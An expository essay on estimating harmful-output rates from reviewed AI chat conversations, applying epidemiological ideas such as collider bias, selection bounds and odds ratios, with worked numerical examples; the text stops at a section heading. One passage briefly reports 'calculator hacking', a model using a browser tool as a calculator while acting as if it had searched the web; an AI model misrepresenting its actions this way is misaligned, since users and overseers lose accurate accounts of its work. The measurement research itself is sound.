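# Collider bias and the test-negative design in estimating harmful-output rates from flagged AI conversations

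## How conversations come to be reviewed, and what is being estimated

Staff at companies that run AI chat services review only a small share of conversations, mostly ones that a user reported or an automated filter flagged. Outside researchers usually see even less. Both groups want to use these conversations to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs, meaning responses that a stated policy or rubric counts as harmful. The difficulty is selection bias, which is error that arises because the observed cases differ systematically from the population of interest. Epidemiologists know this problem well, and those who study vaccines often have to work only with people who sought a test.

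Suppose a service handles ten million conversations in a month, and the company that runs it reviews 10,000 of them and finds harmful outputs in 400. The harmful share of reviewed conversations is 4%, but people usually want the prevalence, written π, which is the share of all conversations in a stated population and period that contain a harmful output. The 400 cases show only that the prevalence that month was at least 0.004%. It could be a hundred times higher, 0.4%, if users and filters missed 99 harmful conversations for each one they caught.

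### Routes to review

A conversation can reach a reviewer through a user's report, an automated classifier (a program that scores text for signs of a violation), an outside complaint, or a random audit. OpenAI describes automated detection, user reports and external notices in *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a moderation page updated in July 2026, and adds that its team "may" review flagged content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of proactive detection and user reports for the parts of Claude.ai that the Act covers.

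A user's report can be a single click. Anthropic's 2024 help page *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* directs people to the thumbs-down button below a response, which also collects ordinary feedback. Reports depend on somebody noticing the harm and objecting to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish harmful material that a user wants (such as a deepfake of someone else), wrong medical or legal advice that a user trusts, and offensive or defamatory content that nobody requested. Someone who wanted the deepfake has no reason to report it, and someone who believed the advice doesn't know it was wrong. Users are therefore best placed to catch unrequested content, though the victim of a defamatory answer may never see the conversation.

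Users also report content that turns out to be harmless. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers found that some reported content broke neither the law nor the company's terms, and closed those reports without action. They moved other reports out of the category the reporter had chosen and into a different one.

Classifiers do not depend on anyone's willingness to complain, but they find only what they were built to find. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run in parallel, each designed to detect a specific type of violation. A harm that nobody anticipated may set off none of them. Anthropic's child-safety figures suggest how much the count depends on the detection method. Its *System Trust and Reporting* lists 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material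 in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown material. These are files that users uploaded, not model outputs, but in both cases a low count from a weak detector is poor evidence that the harm is rare.

Detection is imperfect even for a harm on the list. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues built detectors for eight model behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or encouraging a user to replace human relationships. Their best system had an average recall of 0.76 on human-labelled responses, so it missed about a quarter of the real cases. Its precision was 0.86, so about one flag in seven was wrong. When they ran their detectors on outside collections of conversations,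 they checked only flagged responses and, as they state, could not estimate recall or prevalence there.

Classifiers can also flag a conversation because of what the user submitted rather than what the model produced. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on prompts and uploads as well as on the model's responses. A conversation in which the model refuses a harmful request can therefore enter the review queue without containing any harmful output. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance.

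Outside complaints come from journalists, regulators, victims and anyone else who learns of an incident. They can reveal harms that the company's own detection missed, which is partly why Anthropic compares external threat data with its internal records. But these complaints cover incidents unevenly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries and noted that a single class of reporters often supplies most of the reports. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, which accepts public submissions, come from civil society, so a private harm that no such group hears about is unlikely to appear there.

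In a random audit, staff or an automated grader judge conversations picked by chance, without needing a complaint or flag. The audit may still exclude some users and types of conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ChatGPT traffic uniformly, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. They also excluded Temporary Chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with file attachments. A random sample can also miss very rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a failure must occur in roughly 0.003% of conversations for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

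The unflagged chats that people review may not be a random sample. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that reviewers assess whether responses in "a subset of chats" were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, but it doesn't specify that the subset is chosen at random. Users can change a setting to keep future chats out of this quality review, although Google may still have people read them for safety reasons. If users change the setting before raising a sensitive subject, the quality review misses the kind of conversation that an estimate of harm would need.

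Reports may also arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor with more reports than capacity. Taking the highest-priority reports first dealt better with severe risks, but it could neglect problems that ordinary users raised and discourage them from reporting again. In the simulation, the choice of which reports to review therefore affected the supply of later reports. It is simplest to ignore this effect and assume that reviewers judge every flagged conversation and no others. R = 1 denotes a conversation that someone has judged harmful or harmless, and R = 0 denotes the rest.

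### Three different targets

Prevalence is an absolute rate, so it needs a denominator. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures count enforcement actions against accounts. Converting them into a rate of harmful outputs would require knowing how many conversations took place and how many of them contained harm. Williams and colleagues report a prevalence for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They found that GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses.

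Often the more pressing question is whether a new model is worse than the old one, or this month worse than last. The target is then a ratio of two prevalences. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses falling short of the company's standards in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%, which gives a ratio of 0.35. Such a ratio can be known without knowing either rate, and it can be correct even when the estimates of both rates are wrong. If reviewers catch one harmful conversation in ten under both models, the undercount cancels. It no longer cancels if the company retunes its classifier or moves the report button between the two periods. OpenAI cautions in its EU cover letter that changes to products, policies or measurement methods may produce variation over time.

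The remaining target is an association between harm and some characteristic of the user or the topic, such as whether harmful outputs are more common in conversations about medicine than about cooking, or among new users than among old ones. Epidemiologists usually express such an association as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose 30 of 40 commuters carry umbrellas on a rainy morning and 10 of 40 carry them on a dry morning. The odds are 30 to 10, or 3, on the rainy morning and 10 to 30, or one third, on the dry one. The odds ratio is 9, although the share of commuters with umbrellas is only three times as high on the rainy morning. For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the shares. Prevalences of 0.2% and 0.1% have a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.002.

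### Fixing the unit and the definition of harm

The value of each of these targets depends on what is counted. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user figure is seven times the message figure for psychosis or mania but five times for attachment, so no fixed factor converts one unit into the other. These figures describe the state of the user, not harmful outputs by the model.

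The share of conversations with at least one harmful response can be much higher than the share of responses that are harmful. Suppose every conversation contains 20 model responses and 1% of all responses are harmful. If harmful responses occur independently, about 18% of conversations contain at least one. If each occurs in a different conversation, the figure is 20%, and if they fill whole conversations, it is 1%. For at least some harms, the real figure is probably below the independent case. In one set of multi-turn conversations, Akpinar and colleagues found that the risk factors they studied persisted across adjacent turns far more often than independence would predict.

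The unit also differs between routes to review. A thumbs-down applies to one response, though Anthropic then stores the entire related conversation. Anthropic's automated flags apply to a chat or session, according to its privacy documentation, and its bans apply to an account. Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the final response. OpenAI's EU figures can count one piece of content several times if the company took several actions against it. These counts can't be meaningfully added until they are converted to a common unit.

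Some harm comes from a pattern of responses rather than any single one. An affectionate or flattering reply may be benign once but damaging when repeated over weeks, which is why Akpinar and colleagues measure risky behaviours rather than labelling individual replies as harmful. OpenAI makes a similar point about violence, where a message may look innocent on its own but not as part of a longer pattern.

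The measured prevalence also depends on the rubric and who applies it. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so a different panel could produce a different prevalence from the same conversations. A rubric that follows the company's usage policy will also give a lower figure than one that counts every bad outcome, since, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, policy violations are only a small fraction of harmful interactions. From here on, the unit is the conversation, with H = 1 if at least one response in it is harmful under the stated rubric and H = 0 otherwise.

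### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which. In the basic graph for flagged conversations, two arrows point to reporting. One comes from harm, because people are more likely to report a conversation that went wrong. The other comes from reporting propensity, a user's general tendency to report, which varies widely between users. A further arrow leads from reporting to review. Harm also leads to review through the classifier, whose output depends on the text and not on the user's reporting propensity.

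The causal diagram has no arrow between harm and reporting propensity. This assumption can fail because people who test a model's limits as a hobby may both provoke more harmful outputs and report more of them.

Reporting is a collider, a variable that two others affect. Those two can be unrelated in the whole population but become associated when the analysis is restricted by the collider's value. For example, a restaurant might serve cold soup to fussy and easygoing guests equally often. Easygoing guests complain only when the soup is cold, while fussy guests complain about hot soup too. Someone who read only the complaints would conclude that the kitchen serves cold soup to easygoing guests more often. Analyzing only reviewed conversations risks the same error, because reporting is one way conversations come to be reviewed.

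Vaccine researchers face a similar causal graph, since illness and a habit of seeking care both lead people to get tested. Their test-negative design compares past vaccination between people who test positive and people who test negative. Applying this method to AI conversations depends on whether reviewed conversations that prove harmless, like the reports OpenAI closed without action, can stand in for the people who test negative.

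## What the harmful share of reviewed conversations measures

The harmful share of reviews is the easiest figure to compute from a month's reviewed conversations. It depends on both how much harm occurs and how conversations reach review. If we assume for now that reviewers never misjudge a conversation, three quantities determine the share: the prevalence π of harmful conversations, the probability a that a harmful conversation reaches a reviewer, and the probability b that a harmless one does.

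### How review changes the odds of harm

Harmful conversations make up a fraction π of all traffic, and a fraction a of them reaches review. Harmful reviewed conversations are therefore πa of all traffic. Harmless conversations make up the remaining 1 − π and reach review with probability b, which adds (1 − π)b. Dividing the harmful reviewed conversations by all reviewed conversations gives the harmful share:

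harmful share of reviews = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The relation is simpler in odds. Dividing the harmful reviewed conversations by the harmless reviewed ones gives πa / ((1 − π)b), which rearranges to:

odds of harm among reviewed conversations = (a / b) × odds of harm among all conversations

The odds of harm among reviewed conversations are a/b times the odds among all conversations, where a and b are the chances that a harmful and a harmless conversation get reviewed. If the two chances are equal, the harmful share of reviewed conversations equals the prevalence. In *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* (2024), Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis derived the same relation for COVID-19 tests, with a and b as the chances that a sick person and a healthy person get tested.

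The harmful share would exceed the prevalence whenever a was larger than b, even if every user were equally inclined to report and only harm made review more likely. Differences in reporting propensity also distort comparisons between users, but removing those differences would not make the harmful share match the prevalence.

The harmful share measures the precision of the whole flagging process, and a is the process's recall. Akpinar and colleagues reported both measures for their detectors. A manager deciding whether flags are a good use of reviewers' time needs to know the precision, but high precision is compatible with almost any prevalence.

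### A worked example

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 1,000 of them contain a harmful output, a prevalence of 0.1%. A harmful conversation has a 20% chance of reaching review and a harmless one has a 0.5% chance. Reviewers see 200 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones. The harmful share of reviewed conversations is 200 out of 5,195, or 3.85%. The 200 confirmed cases are 0.02% of all conversations.

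The harmful share of reviewed conversations is more than 38 times the true prevalence, while confirmed cases as a share of all traffic understate the prevalence by a factor of five. The odds of harm are 1 to 999 in all traffic and about 1 to 25 among reviewed conversations. This fortyfold increase matches the ratio of the review rates for harmful and harmless conversations, 20% divided by 0.5%.

Suppose the company makes its report button more prominent, and users send in twice as many harmless conversations but no more harmful ones. The probability b rises to 1%. Reviewers see the same 200 harmful conversations but now 9,990 harmless ones, so the harmful share falls to 1.96%. On a chart of monthly results, the model would look twice as safe, although its behaviour had not changed. A better classifier can make the same model look less safe. If it cut b to 0.25% without changing a, the share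 would rise to about 7.4%.

Confirmed cases as a fraction of traffic would stay at 0.02% in both scenarios, because that fraction is πa and does not involve b. However, better detection would raise it and make the model look worse. If the company doubled a to 40% by adding a filter for a harm it had previously missed, the fraction would double to 0.04% with no change in the model.

COVID-19 testing in Indiana provides a real example of this gap. On 7 April 2020, 21.9% of the state's tests came back positive, according to Benatia and colleagues. On 25–29 April, researchers tested a random sample of residents and found an active infection in 1.74%, according to a published correction, *Erratum* (2020). If the infection rate was similar on the two dates, selection for testing made the odds of infection about 16 times as high among the people tested as among residents overall.

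### Why the data cannot settle the prevalence

A company in the worked example's position knows its total traffic and the results of its reviews, so it knows that 0.02% of conversations were reviewed and harmful and 0.4995% were reviewed and harmless. These two proportions equal πa and (1 − π)b, respectively. Because there are two equations and three unknowns, many combinations of π, a and b fit the data perfectly, as the table shows.

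| Prevalence (π) | Chance of review if harmful (a) | Chance of review if harmless (b) | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 100% | 0.50% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.50% | 40 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.50% | 4 |
| 3.85% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.16 |

Every row produces 200 harmful and 4,995 harmless reviewed conversations out of a million. In the top row the flagging process catches every harmful conversation, and in the bottom row it misses 999 of every 1,000. The data therefore do not identify π. With a larger sample, the company would know its two proportions more precisely but would still have two equations for three unknowns.

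The probability b barely changes in the upper rows. When harm is rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the number of harmless reviews nearly determines b. The uncertainty is in a, because nobody has counted the harmful conversations that went unreviewed.

One more number would be enough to calculate the true prevalence from the reviewed conversations. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) gives a formula for prevalence based on test results and an odds ratio, which is infected people's odds of getting tested divided by uninfected people's. In the worked example, the odds of review are 0.25 for a harmful conversation and about 0.005 for a harmless one. The ratio is 49.75 before rounding, and the formula returns the true prevalence of 0.1%. Even a rough limit on the ratio helps, since a ratio of at least 10 means the prevalence is at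 most 0.42%. But neither this ratio nor *a* can be estimated from reviewed conversations alone, so the ratio has to come from outside evidence or an assumed reporting rate.

Benatia and colleagues used changes over time to estimate how selective testing was. Infection rates change little from day to day, while the number of tests can rise sharply. If the share of positive tests falls on days with more testing, the extra people tested were less likely to be infected, and a steeper fall indicates more selective testing. From US state data for 31 March to 7 April 2020, they estimated 12 infections for every identified case. Their estimate for Indiana on 7 April was 2.3% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 4.8%), far closer to the result of the later random sample than to the 21.9% of tests that were positive.

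An AI company could try something similar by loosening a classifier's threshold overnight and watching how the harmful share changes. The method assumes a curve for how selection weakens as testing grows, and Benatia and colleagues warn that the intervals would be wider if they allowed for doubt about the model. For the service in the example, the curve would have to extend from reviewing one conversation in 200 to reviewing all of them. Harms that the classifier cannot detect at any threshold would not show up in the curve.

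### Bounds on the prevalence

Data that cannot determine the prevalence can still rule out some values. In the worked example, the prevalence is at least 0.02%, based on the 200 confirmed cases, and at most 99.5%, which would require all 994,805 unreviewed conversations to be harmful. These bounds need no assumption about how conversations reach review, but they are too far apart to be very useful. The gap between them equals the unreviewed share of traffic, so reviewing ten times as many conversations would still leave a gap of about 95 percentage points.

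If we assume that unreviewed conversations are harmful no more often than reviewed ones, then at most 3.85% of unreviewed conversations are harmful, and the same limit applies to all traffic. The prevalence therefore lies between 0.02% and 3.85%. The harmful share of reviewed conversations is the upper bound of this range, though it is a poor estimate of the prevalence. The assumption is modest, and it rules out the implausible case in which nearly every unreviewed conversation is harmful.

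This reasoning comes from economics. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, built on Manski's earlier work on missing data and applied it to Illinois, New York and Italy, which had tested between 0.5% and 1.7% of their populations by 6 April 2020. Without an assumption about untested people, the possible infection rates in each place spanned more than 98 percentage points. They then assumed "testing monotonicity", meaning that the infection rate among untested people was no higher than among tested people. They considered this credible because people usually needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. The assumption narrowed the range to 0.1–51.7% for Illinois, 0.8–64.5% for New York and 0.3–51.0% for Italy.

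Those upper bounds are far above the share of positive tests, which was 19.5% in Illinois, because Manski and Molinari also allowed for inaccurate tests. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. Reviewers of AI conversations make mistakes too, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed with one another. If up to 40% of the conversations that reviewers judged harmless were harmful, the upper bound in the worked example would rise from 3.85% to 42%.

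Stoye objected to this way of allowing for error. Assuming that up to 40% of negative results may be wrong keeps the upper bound at 40% or higher, even if every test comes back negative. Stoye preferred an assumption about sensitivity, the chance that a test detects an infection when one is present. If reviewers recognize at least 70% of the harmful conversations they see and never label a harmless one harmful, the upper bound in the worked example is 5.5%. This version suits AI reviews better because a company can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by giving them conversations whose correct label it already knows.

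Errors in the other direction weaken the lower bound. If reviewers wrongly judged 4% of harmless conversations to be harmful, a queue of 5,195 entirely harmless conversations would yield about 208 apparent cases. That is more than the 200 in the example, so the lower bound would be zero. *How many people are infected?* (Ziegler, 2020) describes this problem in data from voluntary mass testing in Austria. The rapid test might have given a false positive for up to 0.47% of uninfected people. In most counties the share of positive results was lower than that, so the test results alone could not rule out an infection rate of zero there.

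Sacks, Menachemi and colleagues (2022) were able to check such bounds against a random sample. In *What can we learn about SARS-CoV-2 prevalence from testing and hospital data?*, they calculated weekly bounds on prevalence in Indiana in 2020. Under test monotonicity, the narrowest bounds, for the week of 12 June, were 0.05% and 4.5%. Hospitals tested patients admitted for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, such as childbirth or a car accident, at much higher rates than the general public. By assuming that these patients were at least as likely to be infected as the general public, the researchers lowered that week's upper bound to 2.2%. The bounds contained the estimates from the state's random-sample survey.

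An AI company could do something similar if it reviews some group of conversations heavily for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when investigating a technical fault. The harmful share in that group could serve as a tighter upper bound if harm is at least as common there as in other traffic and the assumption about unreviewed conversations also holds within the group.

### When unreviewed conversations are worse

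The 3.85% bound assumes that the review probability a is at least as large as b. Sacks and colleagues point out that this assumption need only hold on balance. The bound still applies if some users don't report the worst conversations, as long as harm makes review more likely overall. This is a reasonable expectation for a classifier that targets a well-defined violation.

It is much less safe to assume that users report harmful conversations more often than harmless ones, especially when they like the harmful response. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude.ai conversations, examined the potential for "disempowerment", in which an AI system shapes a person's beliefs, values or actions so heavily that it undermines their own judgment. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Anthropic, summarizing the research, put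 severe potential at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. The study measured potential rather than harmful outputs under a fixed rubric, and a high thumbs-up rate does not prove a low reporting rate.

Suppose 1% of a million conversations contain a harm that users enjoy. Users report 0.1% of those 10,000 conversations and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 10 harmful conversations and 4,950 harmless ones, a harmful share of 0.2%. If an analyst took 0.2% as the upper bound on the harmful rate across all conversations, the true rate would be five times higher than that bound.

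The Austrian testing had selection of this sort by design. It was meant to find undetected infections, so the authorities asked people with typical symptoms and people in quarantine to stay away. Ziegler therefore thought it likely that untested people had a higher infection rate than tested ones. In the city of Graz, about a fifth of residents took part and 0.9% of them tested positive. After allowing for test errors, Ziegler could conclude only that between 0.49% and 79.70% of the city was infected. Assuming a higher rate among untested people had raised the lower bound from 0.10% but did not lower the upper bound. To bring the upper bound down to 3.01%, Ziegler had to assume that untested people were at most twice as likely to be infected as tested ones.

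In the worked example, the same reversal would make 3.85% the lowest possible prevalence instead of the highest. An analyst who does not know whether a exceeds b must use the range from 0.02% to 99.5%.

Stoye notes that selection may also reverse when testing carries a stigma or targets the wrong population. In AI services, a user who asked for something embarrassing may not want a stranger to read the conversation, and a filter for dangerous requests may fill the review queue with refusals and miss wrong medical advice. Then a could be below b for wrong medical advice and far above it for weapons instructions. An upper bound calculated for all harms together might be valid even though the bound for medical advice was not.

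### Incident counts compared with mandatory reports

People outside AI companies rarely know how many conversations took place or how many were reviewed. Often they have only a count of publicly known incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such counts mix the scale of a system's use, the frequency of harm per unit of use and the propensity to report. In the worked example, the 200 confirmed cases are likewise the product of a million conversations, a prevalence of 0.1% and a 20% chance of review, so doubling any one of these would double the count.

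Self-driving cars are an unusual case in which public incidents can be compared with a fuller record. The AI Incident Database contains incidents that the popular or research press covered, and its editors advise readers to treat it as representative of "public incidents" only. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports.

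Abraham and colleagues tested whether the database could at least show the state of the problem, such as whether it was expanding rapidly or under control. They assigned each month to one of six phases, based on the level of incidents relative to the average and the recent trend. They did this separately for the database and the mandatory reports, and the two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months.

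Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond that. It is 1 when two classifications always match and 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts. Given how often each phase occurred in each source, chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7% of months. The observed agreement exceeded this by 5.6 percentage points out of a possible 90.3, so kappa was 0.062. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, and allowing for delays in press coverage did not make the correlation statistically significant.

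The kappa figure partly reflects how sparse the database is. It contained no incidents in 46 months, and those months could not match because they were assigned to a phase that never occurred in the California data. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. The comparison also has problems, because the database includes some incidents from outside California, and Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in a period that spans only 74. The result is good evidence that press-based counts were a poor guide to how collisions changed over time, but the exact value of kappa deserves less weight.

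The sources can move in opposite directions. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in media coverage.

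This comparison covers public incidents, not chats, and its kappa does not measure how well user reports or classifiers track harmful outputs. The operating company can hardly overlook a collision, and reporters choose which collisions to cover. Everyone involved may miss a harmful response, but an automated classifier can scan every conversation regardless of news value. Flagged conversations could therefore track the true rate either more closely or less closely than press reports do.

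A reporting law for chat services might not produce a record as complete as California's. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested an eight-part set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and compared it with existing rules, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. They found that existing rules assess incidents one at a time and so tend to miss harm that accumulates. A company could comply fully without reporting any of the conversations that slowly deepened a user's emotional dependence.

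## How restricting to reviewed conversations creates false associations

When the harmful share overstates the prevalence, it often does so by different amounts for different groups of users, which makes it unreliable for comparing them. Two groups can receive harmful outputs at the same rate and still have very different harmful shares, only because their conversations reached reviewers in different ways.

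### Two independent routes to review

Suppose a service has a million conversations in a month, and 1% contain a harmful output, regardless of the user. A classifier flags half of the harmful conversations and none of the harmless ones. Users also report conversations, whether or not they are harmful. Frequent reporters have 100,000 of the conversations and report 10% of them, while other users have the remaining 900,000 and report 0.1%. The classifier's flags and the users' reports are independent of each other.

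Frequent reporters have 1,000 harmful conversations. The classifier flags 500 of these and users report a tenth of the other 500, so reviewers see 550. Reviewers also see 9,900 of the group's 99,000 harmless conversations, all of them reported by users. The same arithmetic for the other users gives a very different mix of harmful and harmless conversations.

| | Frequent reporters | Other users |
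|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 (1%) | 9,000 (1%) |
| Harmful and reviewed | 550 | about 4,505 |
| Harmless and reviewed | 9,900 | 891 |
| Harmful share of reviews | 5.3% | 83.5% |

The model treats frequent reporters the same as everyone else, but someone who saw only the reviewed conversations would conclude that it treats them far better.

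In the full traffic, how often users report conversations is unrelated to whether their conversations are harmful. The false association arises because conversations are reviewed only if the classifier flags them or a user reports them. This classifier flags only harmful conversations, so harmless ones enter review only through reports. Most reports come from frequent reporters, who account for 10% of traffic but 92% of the harmless conversations under review. Harmful conversations can also enter through the classifier, which flags them regardless of the user, so frequent reporters account for only 11% of the harmful ones. If a reviewed conversation comes from someone who rarely reports, the classifier probably flagged it, so it is probably harmful.

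Review is the collider because harm and a user's tendency to report both affect whether a conversation is reviewed. An imperfect classifier would weaken the false association but not remove it. If the classifier also flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the share of reviewed conversations that were harmful would be 4.8% for frequent reporters and 31.5% for other users.

### When the false association disappears

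Now suppose review has two stages. Frequent reporters report 50% of their conversations and other users report 5%, again regardless of harm. An automated screen then passes every harmful reported conversation to reviewers, along with a random 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewers therefore see 50% of frequent reporters' harmful conversations and 5% of their harmless ones. For other users, the figures are 5% and 0.5%.

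With the same million conversations, reviewers receive 500 harmful and 4,950 harmless conversations from frequent reporters, and 450 harmful and 4,455 harmless ones from other users. The harmful share is 9.2% in both groups, so the false association is gone, even though review is still a collider affected by both harm and reporting propensity.

The estimated rate is still about nine times the true 1%, because harmful conversations remain more likely than harmless ones to be reviewed. This selection bias in the rate is a separate error from collider bias, which distorts the comparison between groups when the chance of review for harmful conversations, relative to harmless ones, differs between the groups.

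The two-stage process also moves the false association into the unreviewed conversations, where 0.53% of frequent reporters' conversations are harmful, against 0.96% of other users'. In the earlier example with two independent routes, the figure was 0.50% for both groups. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) prove in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* that when two unrelated causes both make selection more likely, they must be negatively associated among the selected cases, the unselected cases or both.

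### The general rule for the odds ratio

Within each group of users, as in the traffic as a whole, the odds of harm among reviewed conversations are a/b times the odds among all conversations. Dividing the odds for frequent reporters (group 1) by the odds for other users (group 0) gives:

odds ratio among reviewed conversations = true odds ratio × (a₁/b₁) / (a₀/b₀)

Nguyen and colleagues give the same factor and describe it as well known in epidemiology. In the example with two independent routes to review, harmful conversations are 5.5 times as likely as harmless ones to be reviewed among frequent reporters, and 500.5 times as likely among other users. The factor is 5.5/500.5, or 0.011, which makes frequent reporters' odds of harm relative to other users' look about 91 times lower than they are. With the two-stage process, the ratio is 10 in both groups, so the factor is 1.

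The odds ratio stays the same when the effects of the two causes of review multiply, which means that being a frequent reporter must raise the chance of review by the same factor for harmful and harmless conversations. This is the case when conversations must pass successive independent filters to be reviewed, but not when either of two independent routes is enough. If each cause raises the chance of a different route, the odds ratio always falls. Reviewing a random half of the flagged conversations doesn't change the odds ratio, because it halves all four probabilities of review.

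The distortion can also go the other way. Suppose that frequent reporters in the two-stage process learn to recognize harm, so that only 1% of their harmless conversations reach review instead of 5%. The harmful share of their reviewed conversations rises to 33.6% while the other users' share stays at 9.2%, giving an odds ratio of 5 when the true one is 1. Hospital data can also show false associations in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues adapt figures that Joseph Berkson published in 1946 for a population in which 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. In one hospital sample, the condition affected 4.9% of people with diabetes and 3.3% of the rest. Different admission rates in the same population produced a negative association.

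Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023) write the logarithm of the selection probability as a sum of terms in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*. Here, selection means that a conversation is reviewed. The term for harm shifts the rate of harmful outputs among reviewed conversations, and the interaction term between harm and user group distorts the odds ratio relating the two. If the interaction is zero, the odds ratio among reviewed conversations is correct however large the other terms are.

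This protection does not apply to the ratio of harmful shares. If one model produces harm in 2% of conversations and another in 1%, and harmful conversations are 200 times as likely as harmless ones to reach review for both models, then the harmful shares among reviewed conversations are 80% and 67%, a ratio of only 1.2. The odds ratio among reviewed conversations is 2.02, the same as in the full traffic. Comparing the two shares would therefore badly underestimate the difference between the models. Test-negative studies also rely on the odds ratio.

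Gkatzionis and colleagues checked the rule on a British study that has followed families since the early 1990s. A mother's education should not affect her child's sex, and the two were unrelated among all the families. When the children were about 20, researchers obtained questionnaires for 35.9% of the daughters and 22.0% of the sons, and response also varied with the mother's education. Among the families that responded, education and the child's sex were clearly associated. Gkatzionis and colleagues had data on everyone, so they could compare this distortion with the rule. The logarithm of the odds ratio had shifted by 0.134, and the estimated interaction was 0.133.

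They examined six traits of the mother. Each was associated with responding, as was the child's sex, but they found evidence of an interaction only for education and smoking. Showing that two things both affect review is therefore not enough to show that an association between them is badly distorted.

### Indirect causes of review

Restricting to reviewed conversations can create a false association between two variables even when neither affects review. Suppose a company runs an old model and a new one that are equally safe. Expert users account for half of the million conversations, choose the new model 80% of the time and report 10% of their conversations. Other users choose the new model 40% of the time and report 0.1%. In both groups, one conversation in ten is on a sensitive topic. Harm occurs in 4% of sensitive conversations and 1% of the rest. The classifier flags conversations based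 only on topic, and it flags half of the sensitive ones, harmful or not.

Each model produces harm in 1.3% of all conversations. Among reviewed conversations, the rate is 2.4% for the new model and 3.1% for the old one, so the new model wrongly looks about a fifth safer. Experts report conversations on every topic, so only 38% of their reviewed conversations are sensitive. Other users rarely report, so the classifier flags nearly all of their reviewed conversations, and 98% of these are sensitive. A larger share of the old model's reviewed conversations comes from these other users, so more of them are sensitive and more contain harm.

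Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of the causal graph. Expertise affects both model choice and review, while topic affects both review and harm. Comparing the models within each topic would remove the bias in this example, but an analyst would think to do this only if they knew that topic mattered.

M-bias is usually weaker than the bias between the direct causes. Nguyen and colleagues show that each indirect link multiplies the covariance (how far two variables vary together) by the link's size. Here the link from expertise to model choice is 40 percentage points, and the link from topic to harm is 3 percentage points. The false covariance between model and harm is therefore 0.40 × 0.03, or 1.2%, of the false covariance between expertise and topic.

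The weakness of M-bias matters when an analyst can choose whether to adjust for a variable that is both a collider and a confounder (a common cause of the two things under study). *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) compares the errors from adjusting and not adjusting in a simple model with several links of equal strength. Adjusting gave the smaller error in 71% to 75% of the possible combinations of link strengths. This share is not the probability that adjusting is right in a given study. Analysts of flagged conversations seldom have this choice, because the data were restricted before they received them.

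### COVID-19 testing in UK Biobank

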